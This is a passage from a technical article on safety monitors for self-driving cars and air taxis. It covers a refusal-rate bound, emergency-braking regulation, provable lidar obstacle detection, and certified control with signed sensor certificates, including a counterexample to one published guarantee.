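1 - \beta &\le P_x(A) \le \alpha + \delta && \text{(it usually approves in the safe scene)}
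\end{aligned}$$

and rearranging the last line gives

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

With $\delta = 0.3$ and a risk of $\alpha = 0.01$, the refusal rate $\beta$ must be at least $1 - 0.01 - 0.3 = 0.69$. In at least 69% of the cases where driving on is safe, the monitor must refuse to allow it. Accepting ten times the risk ($\alpha = 0.1$) lowers this minimum only to 60%.

The bound also gives the quality of data that a monitor needs. To keep both error rates at 1%, $\delta$ must be at least 0.98, so the data must almost always reveal which scene it came from. Even a 1% error rate would be poor on the road. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second and wrongly refuses 1% of them would interrupt a safe drive once every ten seconds on average.

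Watching for longer can help, because $\delta$ refers to all the data the monitor has collected by the time it decides. For a standard case, where each measurement is a linear function of the scene plus independent Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on $\delta$ that grows with the square root of the number of measurements. If the limit is 0.03 for one lidar scan, it is 0.3 for a hundred. At ten scans a second, collecting a hundred takes ten seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 150 m. Waiting does not help at all if the two scenes produce identical data whatever the monitor does to investigate.

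The theorem applies only to a pair of scenes and an action that is safe in one and unsafe in the other, so it does not show that driving safely in fog is impossible. Wan and colleagues point out that designers can sometimes rule out the unsafe scene in advance; for example, a fence might keep pedestrians off a warehouse floor. The monitor can also approve only actions that are safe in both scenes. A car moving at walking pace can stop within a couple of metres, so the monitor can approve that speed even if a truck is 14 m away. Alternatively, the monitor can go straight to the fallback. A different sensor can also help, since radar may return different data from the two scenes when lidar does not.

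Control theorists showed in the 1980s that a supervisor cannot meet a requirement that calls for different decisions in situations it can't tell apart. Wan and colleagues do not claim to be the first to show this extreme case. They add the trade-off for situations that are partly distinguishable. They do not calculate $\delta$ for any real sensor or road scene, so the 0.3 above is only an illustration, and nobody can yet use the bound to work out how often a particular car would have to stop.

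The bound does clarify the dispute over simple monitors, because it applies equally to a huge neural network and a few lines of geometry. It also applies to a monitor that checks evidence from the controller, if that evidence comes from the same sensors. Jackson and colleagues' design can therefore at best get round the computational limit, but not this bound. In a blizzard that hides the road, every design has to slow the vehicle, stop it or use a better sensor.

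### Automatic emergency braking

Most new cars already have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes if a collision with something ahead seems imminent and the driver has not reacted. Its record is useful here because manufacturers have had to make this trade-off when choosing how readily it should brake. However, AEB is not a small trusted base, because it assists a driver who remains responsible for the car, and nobody claims that it will prevent collisions whatever the rest of the car does.

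Jackson and colleagues say that AEB is not sensitive in general because it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Late braking makes sense because a driver closing on a slower car may be about to change lanes, and from 50 m back the sensors may return the same data whether or not the driver plans to. A system that brakes at that point will annoy many drivers who had the situation under control. Waiting removes the uncertainty but also uses up the room to stop. Uber made a similar choice when it put a one-second delay before emergency braking in the car that crashed at Tempe.

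In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a standard that would force manufacturers to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) more sensitive. According to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 requires new cars and light trucks to avoid any collision with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

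Avoiding contact at 100 km/h is much harder than at city speeds. Braking at 7.5 m/s², as in the earlier example, a car needs about 51 m to stop from 100 km/h, compared with 15 m from 54 km/h. At 51 m, a stopped truck looks less than a third as wide and as high as it does at 15 m, so a lidar or camera gets roughly a twelfth as many points or pixels from it. The system has to decide earlier and with less data, which makes false alarms harder to avoid.

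The standard also includes two false activation tests, in which the car must not brake sharply. In one, the car drives over a steel plate lying in the road, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. These are sensible choices, since a steel plate reflects radar strongly and parked cars are common. But two scenes can't establish that a system tolerates harmless objects in general. Even showing that it fails at most once in a thousand times would take thousands of tests without a failure.

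Manufacturers objected to the standard on both counts, and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a court to overturn it. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that the group called the requirement to avoid contact at up to 62 mph unrealistic. Its president also said that the standard would "endlessly" frustrate drivers. Manufacturers have an interest in a weaker rule, but NHTSA's own tests partly support the complaint. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that AEB struggled at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 model-year cars.

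On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give large manufacturers until September 2031 to comply, instead of September 2029, and small manufacturers until September 2032. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although some of the trade press, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, reported the extension as already decided.

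The clearest evidence of false alarms comes from heavy trucks, which the standard does not cover. In May 2023, NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle in the road, in some cases stopping completely in a travel lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. Truck drivers have also told regulators about systems that braked for overpass shadows or for guardrails on bends.

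Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver on a snowy Michigan highway whose truck braked for no reason, jackknifed and nearly hit the median. The article argues against requiring AEB on trucks, and one story and 18 complaints do not give a failure rate, because nobody has compared them with the number of miles driven. But they do show why tolerance is a safety property. An 80,000-pound truck that stops without warning endangers its driver and everyone behind it.

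AEB can still prevent many collisions without being sensitive enough to guarantee that there will be none. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, though these figures are forecasts rather than measured reductions in crashes. Jackson and colleagues likewise say that monitors lacking one of the three properties are useful but not sufficient to ensure safety.

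Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can brake late because the driver should have braked already. A monitor in a driverless car has no such backup, so it has to act while there is still room to stop, and at that distance it has less data to go on. If it stops the car for a snow shower, nobody is at the wheel to see that the road is clear and drive on.

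## How much must a car perceive to avoid hitting something?

A car needs to know much less to avoid hitting a stalled truck than to drive across a town, where it has to recognise pedestrians, traffic lights and lane markings. Perception Simplex relies on that difference. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out what a monitor has to detect to prevent a collision, and proved when a simple lidar algorithm will detect it. In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) then built an early version of the monitor around that algorithm.

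### A distance and a line on the road

The usual outputs of a perception system include each object's class, such as "truck" or "cyclist". A car does not need the class to avoid a collision. Suppose the obstacles around the car occupy the areas $O_1, \dots, O_M$, and write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For any position $x$ of the car,

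$$\prod_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[x \notin O_i] = \mathbf{1}[x \notin O_1 \cup \dots \cup O_M].$$

The left side checks the obstacles one at a time, and the right side checks whether $x$ lies in the combined occupied area. Both checks always give the same answer, so the car only needs to know which ground is occupied, not what occupies it or where one obstacle ends and the next begins.

Detecting obstacles without classifying them removes a known source of failure. A network that does both in one step can miss an obstacle because it cannot classify it. Bansal and colleagues count the Tempe crash as an example. But the car must also predict where a moving obstacle will be over the next few seconds, and knowing the obstacle's class helps with that.

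An object's height matters only for deciding whether the car can fit under it, as with an overhead sign. The car can also ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle. If a wall separates the car from oncoming traffic, avoiding the wall is enough to avoid the traffic.

Distance matters, but an error is dangerous only when the monitor places the truck too far away, because the car may then brake too late. Placing the truck too close makes the car brake early. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on how much the monitor can overestimate the distance.

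For each obstacle, the monitor therefore needs a distance with a bounded error and a line on the road that the car must not cross. The line passes through the obstacle's nearest point, at a right angle to the direction from the lidar to that point, and is as wide as the obstacle appears from the car. The monitor redraws the line with every scan.

This reduction also makes the missing specification easier to write. "A solid surface of at least a given height, within a given distance" is easy to define, unlike "a pedestrian", so engineers can try to prove that an algorithm detects it.

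### Finding the truck in the lidar data

The algorithm is Depth Clustering, which Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss had published several years earlier. It detects obstacles by looking for sudden changes in slope. A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, and in each direction they return a column of points that begins on the road near the car. The algorithm works up the column, joins each point to the one below it, and calculates the slope of the join:

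$$\alpha_r = \arctan\frac{|R_{r-1}\sin\xi_{r-1} - R_r\sin\xi_r|}{|R_{r-1}\cos\xi_{r-1} - R_r\cos\xi_r|}.$$

$R_r$ is the distance beam $r$ measures, and $\xi_r$ is the beam's angle below the horizontal. The top of the fraction is the difference in height between the two points, and the bottom is the difference in horizontal distance. The algorithm assumes the lowest point is on the road. When the slope changes by more than a threshold, it marks the point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at 10°.

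Suppose the lidar is 2 m above the road, its beams are 0.32° apart, and the truck is 20 m ahead. For simplicity, assume the back of the truck is a flat wall that reaches the road. One beam hits the road half a metre in front of the truck. The next two hit the truck 6 cm and 17 cm above the road. The slope from the road to the lower point on the truck is about 7°, which is too small to count. But the slope between the two points on the truck is 90°, a change of 83°, so the algorithm marks the truck as an obstacle.

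The proof for a vertical surface on flat ground takes only a few lines. Let $\alpha$ be the slope from the last road point to the lowest point on the obstacle. The road has a slope of zero, so the slope changes by $\alpha$ there. If another beam hits the obstacle, the next slope is 90°, so the slope changes again by $90° - \alpha$. These two changes add up to 90°, and therefore

$$\max(\alpha,\; 90° - \alpha) \ge 45°.$$

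At least one of them exceeds any threshold below 45°, so the algorithm always detects an obstacle that two successive beams hit.

One beam may not be enough to detect an obstacle. In the example, only the beam that arrives at a height of 6 cm would hit a plank 10 cm high at the same distance. The slope would be 7°, so the algorithm would treat the plank as road.

Bansal and colleagues then extend the result to sloping surfaces, surfaces that begin above the ground, hills, and errors in the measured distances. Surfaces that begin above the ground matter because they include the sides of trailers, and cars on Autopilot had failed to detect trucks or trailers in two of the fatal crashes. The algorithm cannot detect a surface whose slope is below the threshold, which is reasonable for a gentle ramp. The proof covers only the algorithm, so the C++ program that runs it would need to be verified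 separately.

### From height to speed

The beams of a lidar spread out, so the gaps between them grow with distance and an obstacle has to be taller to catch two of them. The exact minimum height moves up and down as individual beams pass over the obstacle. To get a usable rule, Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line that is never below it. The result is a detectability model, a proved statement of which obstacles, at which distances, a given algorithm and sensor will always detect. For the simulated lidar in their driving tests, the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height $y$ metres at a distance of $x$ metres if

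$$y \ge 0.037x - 0.034.$$

It may also detect lower or more distant obstacles, but the proof does not promise this.

Bansal and colleagues take the back of a sedan to be 0.75 m high. Solving for $x$ gives a guaranteed detection distance of $(0.75 + 0.034)/0.037 \approx 21.2$ m, which is about a fifth of the lidar's 100 m range.

The car must be able to stop within that distance. If $L$ is the longest delay between a lidar measurement and the command to brake, and $a$ is the deceleration, a car at speed $v$ needs

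$$D = vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Multiplying by $2a$ gives the quadratic equation $v^2 + 2aLv - 2aD = 0$, whose positive solution is the highest safe speed:

$$v = \sqrt{a^2L^2 + 2aD} - aL.$$

With $a = 7.5$ m/s², $L = 0.01$ s and a safety margin of 0.1 m, $D$ is about 21.1 m and the safe speed is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. If the algorithm could guarantee detection out to 100 m, the same formula would allow 139 km/h. For an obstacle of this height, the guaranteed detection distance, not the sensor's range, therefore limits the safe speed.

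The limit depends heavily on which obstacles the guarantee has to include. With the same formula and lidar, the results are:

| Minimum obstacle height | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 9 m | 41 km/h |
| 0.75 m | 21 m | 64 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 41 m | 89 km/h |
| 3.7 m | 100 m (the lidar's range) | 139 km/h |

A person lying in the road may be no more than 0.3 m high, and extending the guarantee to cover that person lowers the speed limit from 64 km/h to 41 km/h. Bansal and colleagues suggest that safety standards should set the minimum obstacle height and engineers should then choose a lidar to meet it. A lidar with twice as many beams in the same field of view would roughly double the detection distance for a 0.75 m obstacle, which would raise the limit to about 90 km/h.

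The speed limit applies even on an empty road with every part of the car working, because an obstacle that the main controller has missed could be just beyond the guaranteed distance. The car has to be moving slowly enough to stop before hitting the obstacle once the monitor detects it. At 15 m/s, the car in the running example is within the limit, so the monitor will detect the truck in time for the car to stop.

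The limit of 17.71 m/s leaves little safety margin. The formula calls for the longest possible delay, but the 0.01 s used here is closer to the average. In Bansal and colleagues' timings, the monitor took under 8 ms on average, while the worst cases were 38 ms for detecting obstacles and 10 ms for deciding what to do. Their test on recorded road data also accepted distances that were too long by up to 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance, or about 1.2 m at this range. Allowing for both lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17 m/s, but without this correction a car travelling at 17.71 m/s could stop a metre or two too late. Slow brakes would lower the limit more. If they raised the total delay to half a second, it would be 14.4 m/s.

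### When the monitor brakes

For each obstacle in its own list, the monitor checks whether the main controller's perception system has reported something that covers the same line at an acceptable distance. If so, the monitor leaves the main controller in charge instead of braking.

If the perception system has missed the obstacle, the monitor calculates where the car and the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop. If those areas overlap, the monitor brakes as hard as possible. Otherwise, it only reports the missed obstacle to the main controller.

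This rule deals with both errors from the braking example, whether the truck is reported much too far away or not reported at all. Either way, nothing in the perception system's list covers the truck's line at the right distance, so the monitor treats the truck as missed. If the error is already present when the truck is 21 m away, the car can still stop.

The rule does not cover errors in speed. The monitor compares only positions, so if the perception system reported a truck in the right place but with the wrong speed, the monitor would count the truck as detected. The monitor also does not intervene if the perception system reports the truck correctly and the planner drives into it.

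Bansal and colleagues chose this deliberately, and give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The monitor brakes until the main controller detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Hitting the deer may be better than colliding with another vehicle, and the monitor cannot compare the two.

The guarantee therefore rules out only those collisions with stationary obstacles that happen because the perception system failed to detect the obstacle. Ruling out all collisions with stationary obstacles would still require the planner to be in the trusted base. A stricter monitor could remove that requirement by braking for any obstacle within the stopping distance, regardless of what the main controller had reported, but the car would then also stop in many situations where it could have steered around the obstacle.

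Bansal and colleagues later acknowledged that Perception Simplex, even with its narrower guarantee, can substantially reduce a car's performance when nothing is wrong with the car's learned perception, partly because the system's only response is a full stop. They have since proposed letting the monitor use some learned outputs.

### Tests on recorded roads

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of self-driving car sensor recordings in which people have drawn a box around each object. They picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random from a set of 202, including city streets, highways and residential areas.

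The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each obstacle once for every frame it appears in. Removing those closer than 6.7 m, where the main lidar has no road point to start from, left 93,030. Of these, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. In an automatic comparison, the algorithm detected 7,402 of the 7,565, with at least 75% of each obstacle's line covered and the distance within the permitted error.

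The researchers then checked the other 163 by hand. They judged that in 153 cases the human label was larger than the real obstacle or out of place, which made a good detection seem to fall short. In one of these, the detection covered 73.5% of an oversized label. The remaining 10 all involved one vehicle in consecutive frames. The algorithm had split the vehicle into two boxes and the automatic comparison had ignored one of them, but the algorithm had not mistaken the vehicle for road. After these corrections, no missed obstacles remained.

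The 7,565 cases are not independent, because the same parked car may appear in dozens of frames with almost the same lidar points. If they were independent, zero misses would show with 99% confidence that the algorithm misses fewer than about one obstacle in 1,600. The most cautious approach counts each scene as one trial. Sixteen scenes without a miss are compatible, at the same confidence, with a miss in as many as a quarter of all such scenes. The real strength of the evidence is somewhere between these extremes, and the paper does not give the number of distinct obstacles, which would help narrow the range.

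The inspection is also open to bias, because the people who judged the 163 failures had an interest in the result and did not check the 7,402 passes in the same way. Their explanations are plausible, and splitting a vehicle into two boxes is clearly a different problem from failing to detect it. Still, an independent team should judge the failures again, because the miss rate is either zero or about 2% depending on how they are classified.

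The test is most useful as a check on the later steps of the algorithm, which the proof does not cover. Those steps group points into boxes and could have discarded obstacles that the proved step found, but they apparently did not in these scenes.

### Tests in simulation

Bansal and colleagues also tested the whole monitor in a driving simulator, with Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo 5.0, as the main controller. Each run started with the car heading for a stationary vehicle. They used eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and ten starting distances from 10 to 100 m, and repeated each combination ten times, for 800 runs in each of three configurations.

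In one configuration, the main controller crashed at the start and the monitor braked immediately, which is the best that braking alone can achieve. In another, the researchers injected a fault that made the monitor treat the obstacle as missed, and the monitor braked once its own algorithm detected the obstacle. In the third, nothing failed.

Below the limit of 17.71 m/s, the worst result in ten repetitions for the monitor with the injected fault was the same as for immediate braking at every combination of speed and distance. Immediate braking is a fairer standard than zero collisions, because a car that starts at 15 m/s and 10 m from an obstacle cannot stop in time when braking at 7.5 m/s², however good its monitor is.

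Above the limit, the guarantee no longer holds. At 20 m/s, for example, the car needs nearly 27 m to stop, but the algorithm is guaranteed to detect the obstacle only within 21 m. Many runs above the limit still ended in a safe stop because the algorithm often detected the obstacle earlier than guaranteed, and when the car started far away, the main controller had sometimes already slowed it down. The results exclude the 0.3% of runs in which the car went out of control and left the road, all of which started at 35 or 40 m/s.

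These results support the formula but are not a close test of it. The tested speeds nearest the limit were 15 and 20 m/s, so an error of 1 or 2 m/s in the limit could have gone unnoticed. In the early version of these tests, the monitor also ran on the same computer as the main controller, so its isolation was not tested.

### When the proof applies

The safe speed calculation assumes that the obstacle is stationary or moving away. An oncoming car also travels over part of the stopping distance, and moving obstacles need separate treatment.

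Fog, dust, and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can break the assumption that every lidar beam returns from the first solid surface it hits. Bansal and colleagues exclude deliberate interference with the lidar.

The obstacle has to be wide enough to fill the gap between neighbouring columns of beams. For the lidar in the Waymo recordings, this gap is about 18 cm at 75 m and 5 cm at 21 m, so the lidar might miss a thin pole at long range. The algorithm also needs a road point in front of the obstacle as the reference for the slope. The nearest road point for that lidar is 6.7 m away, so a car needs extra sensors near the ground to cover anything closer.

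Weather is the hardest of these conditions to handle. The safe speed grows roughly with the square root of the distance, so Bansal and colleagues conclude from their rule of thumb for lidar range that a car should slow to about a third of its clear-weather limit in haze and a tenth in dense fog. This is more cautious than necessary when the detectability model already sets a lower limit. For the 100 m lidar and the 0.75 m obstacle, haze would cut the range to 10 m and the safe speed to about 44 km/h. Dense fog would cut them to 1 m and about 13 km/h, before any reduction for a wet road.

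The car can only slow down for fog if something measures the fog. Bansal and colleagues treat measuring fog as a separate problem and refer to existing methods. But if the measurement is wrong, the car drives too fast for its monitor, so whatever measures the fog belongs to the trusted base and needs the same scrutiny as the obstacle detector.

When the air is too thick for the car to drive at a useful speed, the early version of the design has the main controller find a safe place to stop, unless the monitor has detected a dangerous fault. This is gentler than an emergency stop in the lane, but it relies on the main controller when the monitor can no longer check it.

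### Landing an air taxi

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to an air taxi that descends vertically onto a landing pad. Unlike most aircraft, it can hover, so it has a fallback similar to a car's. If an obstacle does not move and the main controller never detects it, the air taxi needs remote human help to land.

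A lidar under the aircraft scans the pad, with one beam pointing straight down. The slope test works outwards from that beam, as it works up from the road in a car. But the beam might hit an obstacle on the pad, so the monitor compares the measured distance with the aircraft's altitude above the pad. If the measured distance is too short, something is in the way. This check adds the aircraft's position sensors and the pad's recorded altitude to the trusted base.

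The detection guarantee is simpler and more cautious than the one for cars. An obstacle's surface must be large enough in each dimension for two successive beams to hit it. If the beams are 1° apart, a surface 1 m across meets this condition up to about 29 m away.

The main change concerns braking. Perception Simplex assumes a fixed deceleration, which has to be low enough to achieve in the worst conditions. For the air taxi, Bansal and colleagues calculated this as 1.34 m/s², assuming a strong wind, 10% extra weight and two failed engines. In ordinary conditions, the aircraft can decelerate about three times as hard.

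The design estimates in flight how hard the aircraft can brake. The flight controller predicts the aircraft's speed and compares it with the actual speed. The difference shows how much wind, weight or lost thrust is affecting the aircraft, and the controller uses it to calculate the available deceleration. The monitor keeps a short history of these estimates and uses the lowest one to set the speed limit.

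In a simulated descent from 100 m, this reduced the landing time by 34%. There were no collisions in any of the four scenarios, which included one with an obstacle directly below the aircraft and one with an obstacle slightly to the side. The simulation had no main controller, so every obstacle the monitor detected counted as one the main controller had missed.

The faster descent weakens the guarantee, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. With a deceleration of 4.25 m/s², the average in their simulation, and a guaranteed detection distance of 29 m, the aircraft may descend at 15.6 m/s, ignoring delays. If a gust and two engine failures suddenly reduced its deceleration to 1.34 m/s², the monitor would lower the speed limit at once, but the aircraft would need about 91 m to stop. Until it had slowed down, it could hit an obstacle even if the monitor had detected it at the guaranteed distance.

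Bansal and colleagues argue that a collision would require several unlikely events at once, and that the algorithm often detects obstacles earlier than it has to. This is plausible, but none of the four scenarios included a sudden loss of thrust. Bansal and colleagues also point out that the true worst case is hard to determine, so a fixed value may be wrong too.

The same method could help a car when its brakes or the road surface change, but it may work less well than in an aircraft. An aircraft uses its engines throughout the descent, which provides continuing evidence about them, while a car on a clear road may not brake for several minutes. The car could then reach a patch of ice with a braking estimate made on dry asphalt.

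## Can an untrusted controller prove to a simple checker that its action is safe?

In Perception Simplex, the monitor looks for obstacles itself. In certified control, which Jackson and colleagues developed at MIT with the Toyota Research Institute, the main controller has to find evidence that its proposed action is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence.

The controller sends the evidence in a certificate, which contains the proposed action, signed sensor data and, where needed, an interpretation of the data. The car carries out the action if the certificate passes the check and brakes if it doesn't.

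Having the controller supply a safety certificate can keep the trusted base small, because a certificate is often much harder to find than to check. The controller can use neural networks of any size to find one. If a network makes a mistake, the certificate may fail the check and the car may stop unnecessarily, but as long as the check is sound, it will not approve an unsafe action.

### Finding and checking

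*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* traces the idea to a series of articles by Manuel Blum and co-authors that began in 1988, and illustrates it with sorting. Sha's wrapper, described earlier, protected a list by limiting what the fast sorting program could do to it. A self-certifying program has no such limits, but along with the sorted list $b$ it has to output a list of positions $\pi$, which records where each item stood in the original list $a$. The checker confirms that

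$$b(1) \le b(2) \le \dots \le b(n) \quad\text{and}\quad b(i) = a(\pi(i)) \text{ for every } i,$$

and that $\pi$ uses every position exactly once.

If $a$ is (7, 3, 5), a correct program outputs (3, 5, 7) and the positions (2, 3, 1). A faulty program that loses the 5 and outputs (3, 3, 7) would have to list position 2 for both 3s, and the checker would reject the repetition. The same checker works for every sorting program, and it is short enough to verify formally.

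Checkers can contain mistakes too. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) used formal methods to validate checkers from LEDA, a commercial library of geometric and combinatorial algorithms, and found a fault in one case.

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* applied the idea to programs from untrusted sources. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. Anyone who wants to run a program on that computer has to supply a proof that the program complies. Finding the proof may be slow and need human help, but a simple algorithm can check it quickly. The owner has to trust only that algorithm and the policy. If someone alters the program or the proof, the check usually fails. If it still passes, the program complies with the policy, so the owner doesn't need a cryptographic signature.

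In certified control, the sensor signs its data, so the controller can choose which readings to include in its certificate but cannot invent any. The signatures are necessary because the certificate is a claim about the road, and the monitor cannot tell from a lidar point whether the lidar really measured it. A computer checking a program does not need signatures, because it can examine every instruction.

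### What a lidar point proves

If a laser pulse travels 40 m before it reflects, nothing solid stood along that line. Enough of these lines, passing close together through the space ahead, show that the space contains no obstacle above a certain size.

Under certified control, missing data is therefore a reason to stop. If fog blocks the laser pulses, the controller lacks the points it needs for its certificate, and the car stops. This requires no separate measurement of the fog. In Perception Simplex, the car may continue when the monitor finds no obstacle, so a trusted component has to measure fog in case it is hiding one.

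Jackson and colleagues define the check precisely. Each point has a forward distance $f$ from the lidar, a position $r$ to the right and a height $u$. The monitor requires a minimum distance $D$, which is at least the car's stopping distance. It projects every point along its line of sight onto an imaginary upright plane at distance $D$:

$$(f, r, u) \mapsto \left(D,\; \frac{rD}{f},\; \frac{uD}{f}\right).$$

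A rectangle on this plane represents the cross-section of the lane. The controller arranges its points in rows and gives each row a nominal height. The monitor then checks three things:

- **Distance:** every point has $f \ge D$.
- **Spread:** every row reaches both side edges of the rectangle, and the nominal heights reach its top and bottom.
- **Density:** neighbouring points in a row are at most $\delta$ apart, neighbouring nominal heights are at most $U$ apart, and every point is within $d$ of its row's nominal height.

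Because of the projection, the allowed gap is an angle, so the check can rule out smaller obstacles nearby than far away. With one setting Richmond considered, the certificate rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, but only those at least 90 cm wide at 96 m.

### A pedestrian and a snow shower

For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop, and $D$ is set to 20 m. The rectangle is 3 m wide and the lidar's points are 10 cm apart on the plane, so a complete row has 31 points. The largest allowed gap $\delta$ is 0.5 m.

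A pedestrian half a metre wide stands 14 m ahead. Projected onto the plane, the pedestrian is $0.5 \times 20/14 \approx 0.71$ m wide and covers eight neighbouring points. On another day the road is empty, but snowflakes close to the car block eight points in the same row, only two of which are next to each other.

| What the controller does | Result for this row | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the pedestrian's points | Eight points are only 14 m away | Refuse |
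| Leaves out the pedestrian's points | Largest gap is 0.9 m | Refuse |
| Leaves out the snow | Largest gap is 0.3 m | Accept |

A monitor that only counted close points would find eight out of 31 in both scenes. The certificate check can distinguish the scenes because it also depends on where the missing points are. If the snow is heavy enough to leave large gaps, the check fails, so certificates are still limited by what the sensor data can reveal.

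The controller does not have to send all the points. If the rectangle is 1.5 m high and the rows are 0.3 m apart, six rows cover it. Seven points per row, half a metre apart, are enough, so a grid of 42 points passes. Richmond's controller thins its points in a similar way, moving along each row and always taking the furthest point within the allowed gap. On one recorded scan, this reduced more than 25,000 points to about 70 and cut the monitor's running time from 3.3 to 0.6 milliseconds, but it added about the same amount of time to the controller.

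### Testing the proof

The guarantee depends on the line segment lemma. Let $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$ be the horizontal positions of the points in a row. Suppose $x_0$ is at or beyond the left edge $L$, $x_{n-1}$ is at or beyond the right edge $R$, and neighbouring points are at most $\delta$ apart. Then any stretch $[s, t]$ between the edges that is longer than $\delta$ contains at least one of the points.

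To prove it, let $x_i$ be the last point in the list with $x_i \le s$. There is such a point, because $x_0 \le L \le s$. It is not the final point of the row, because $x_{n-1} \ge R \ge t > s$. The next point therefore exists and satisfies

$$s < x_{i+1} \le x_i + \delta \le s + \delta < t,$$

so it lies inside the stretch.

An obstacle that is wider than $\delta$ and crosses the row must therefore cover one of the certificate's points. But the pulse for that point travelled at least as far as the plane at $D$, which a solid obstacle in the way would have prevented. So there is no such obstacle closer than $D$. Jackson and colleagues checked a slightly different version of the lemma with an automatic prover for rows of up to about 100 points, but the argument above works for any number.

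They then claim that the certificate rules out every obstacle wider than $\delta$ and taller than $U + d$. The claim about height is wrong, as my counterexample shows. Let $U = 0.20$ m and $d = 0.05$ m, so the claimed limit is 0.25 m. The controller gives two neighbouring rows nominal heights of 1.00 m and 0.80 m, but the upper row's points are all at 1.05 m and the lower row's are all at 0.75 m. The rows pass because every point is within 0.05 m of its nominal height and the nominal heights are 0.20 m apart. The real gap between the rows is 0.30 m, so an obstacle 0.28 m tall and of any width, reaching from 0.76 m to 1.04 m, fits between them without covering any points.

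The correct limit is $U + 2d$, because the upper row can be too high by $d$ while the lower row is too low by $d$. This limit is sufficient because removing a strip of height $d$ from both the top and the bottom of an obstacle taller than $U + 2d$ leaves a part taller than $U$. By the lemma, that part contains a row's nominal height, so all the points of that row are within the obstacle's full height. We can fix the guarantee either by limiting it to obstacles taller than $U + 2d$ or by keeping the 0.25 m limit and reducing $U$ to 0.15 m.

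The published specification also has a more serious gap, which the paper does not mention. It never requires the number of nominal heights to equal the number of rows. A controller could send two nominal heights, one at the top of the rectangle and one at the bottom, and no rows. The height check would pass, and the other checks would pass because there would be no points to test. The printed program would then approve driving on even though the certificate contained no lidar data. Richmond had considered a certificate with no points and expected the spread check to reject it. Adding one line that compares the two numbers would fix this.

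Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the program meets its specification, and neither problem contradicts that proof. Both problems concern whether meeting the specification keeps the vehicle safe on the road, which the safety case must also show. Even for a program this short, that is harder to show than the correctness of the code.

The certificate can also miss low objects between the car and the rectangle, because it covers only the lines of sight from the lidar to the rectangle, which converge towards the lidar. If the lidar is 2 m above the road and the rectangle starts 0.2 m above the road at 20 m, the lowest line of sight is 1.1 m above the road at 10 m. A stationary child 1 m tall would have blocked the certificate when the car was 20 m away, but a child of the same height who steps out 10 m ahead could be below every line that the monitor checks.

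### Who sets the limits?

In the 2021 specification, the certificate includes the minimum distance, the lane edges and the allowed gaps. If the controller could choose these values freely, the check would be useless. With the minimum distance $D$ set to 10 m, a stalled truck 14 m ahead would pass the distance check, and with the allowed gap $\delta$ set to 5 m, the controller could leave out the truck's points without creating too large a gap.

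Richmond's prototype used a fixed lane size and minimum distance in the monitor, and an allowed gap specified in advance. A full-size car would need a minimum distance that changes with its speed. The monitor could calculate this from a trusted speed measurement and an assumption about the brakes and the road. The model car could not measure its speed accurately enough, so the prototype assumed it was always travelling at its maximum speed.

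The controller can safely supply the points and the nominal heights, because the monitor tests these against signed data. The monitor also needs the lane edges, because on a bend the car's path leaves the rectangle straight ahead of it. Lane edges are harder to check. Either the software that finds the lane must be part of the trusted base, or the controller must also provide evidence of where the lane runs.

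### Signing the data

In the simplest signature scheme that Richmond tested, the lidar and the monitor share a secret number $s$. For each point $p$ measured at time $t$, the lidar sends

$$t,\quad p,\quad H(p \,\|\, t \,\|\, s),$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $\|$ means joining the values together. The monitor calculates the same hash and compares the two. The controller does not know $s$, so it cannot produce the right hash for an invented point. The time lets the monitor reject old data, such as a picture of the road before the truck stalled. The secret and the clocks in the lidar and the monitor therefore belong to the trusted base.

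On a 2017 laptop, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 ms with a shared secret. Ed25519, a public-key scheme that needs no shared secret, took 18 ms, and two older public-key schemes took more than half a second. The lidar produced a scan every 50 ms, so Richmond concluded that the shared secret and Ed25519 were both fast enough.

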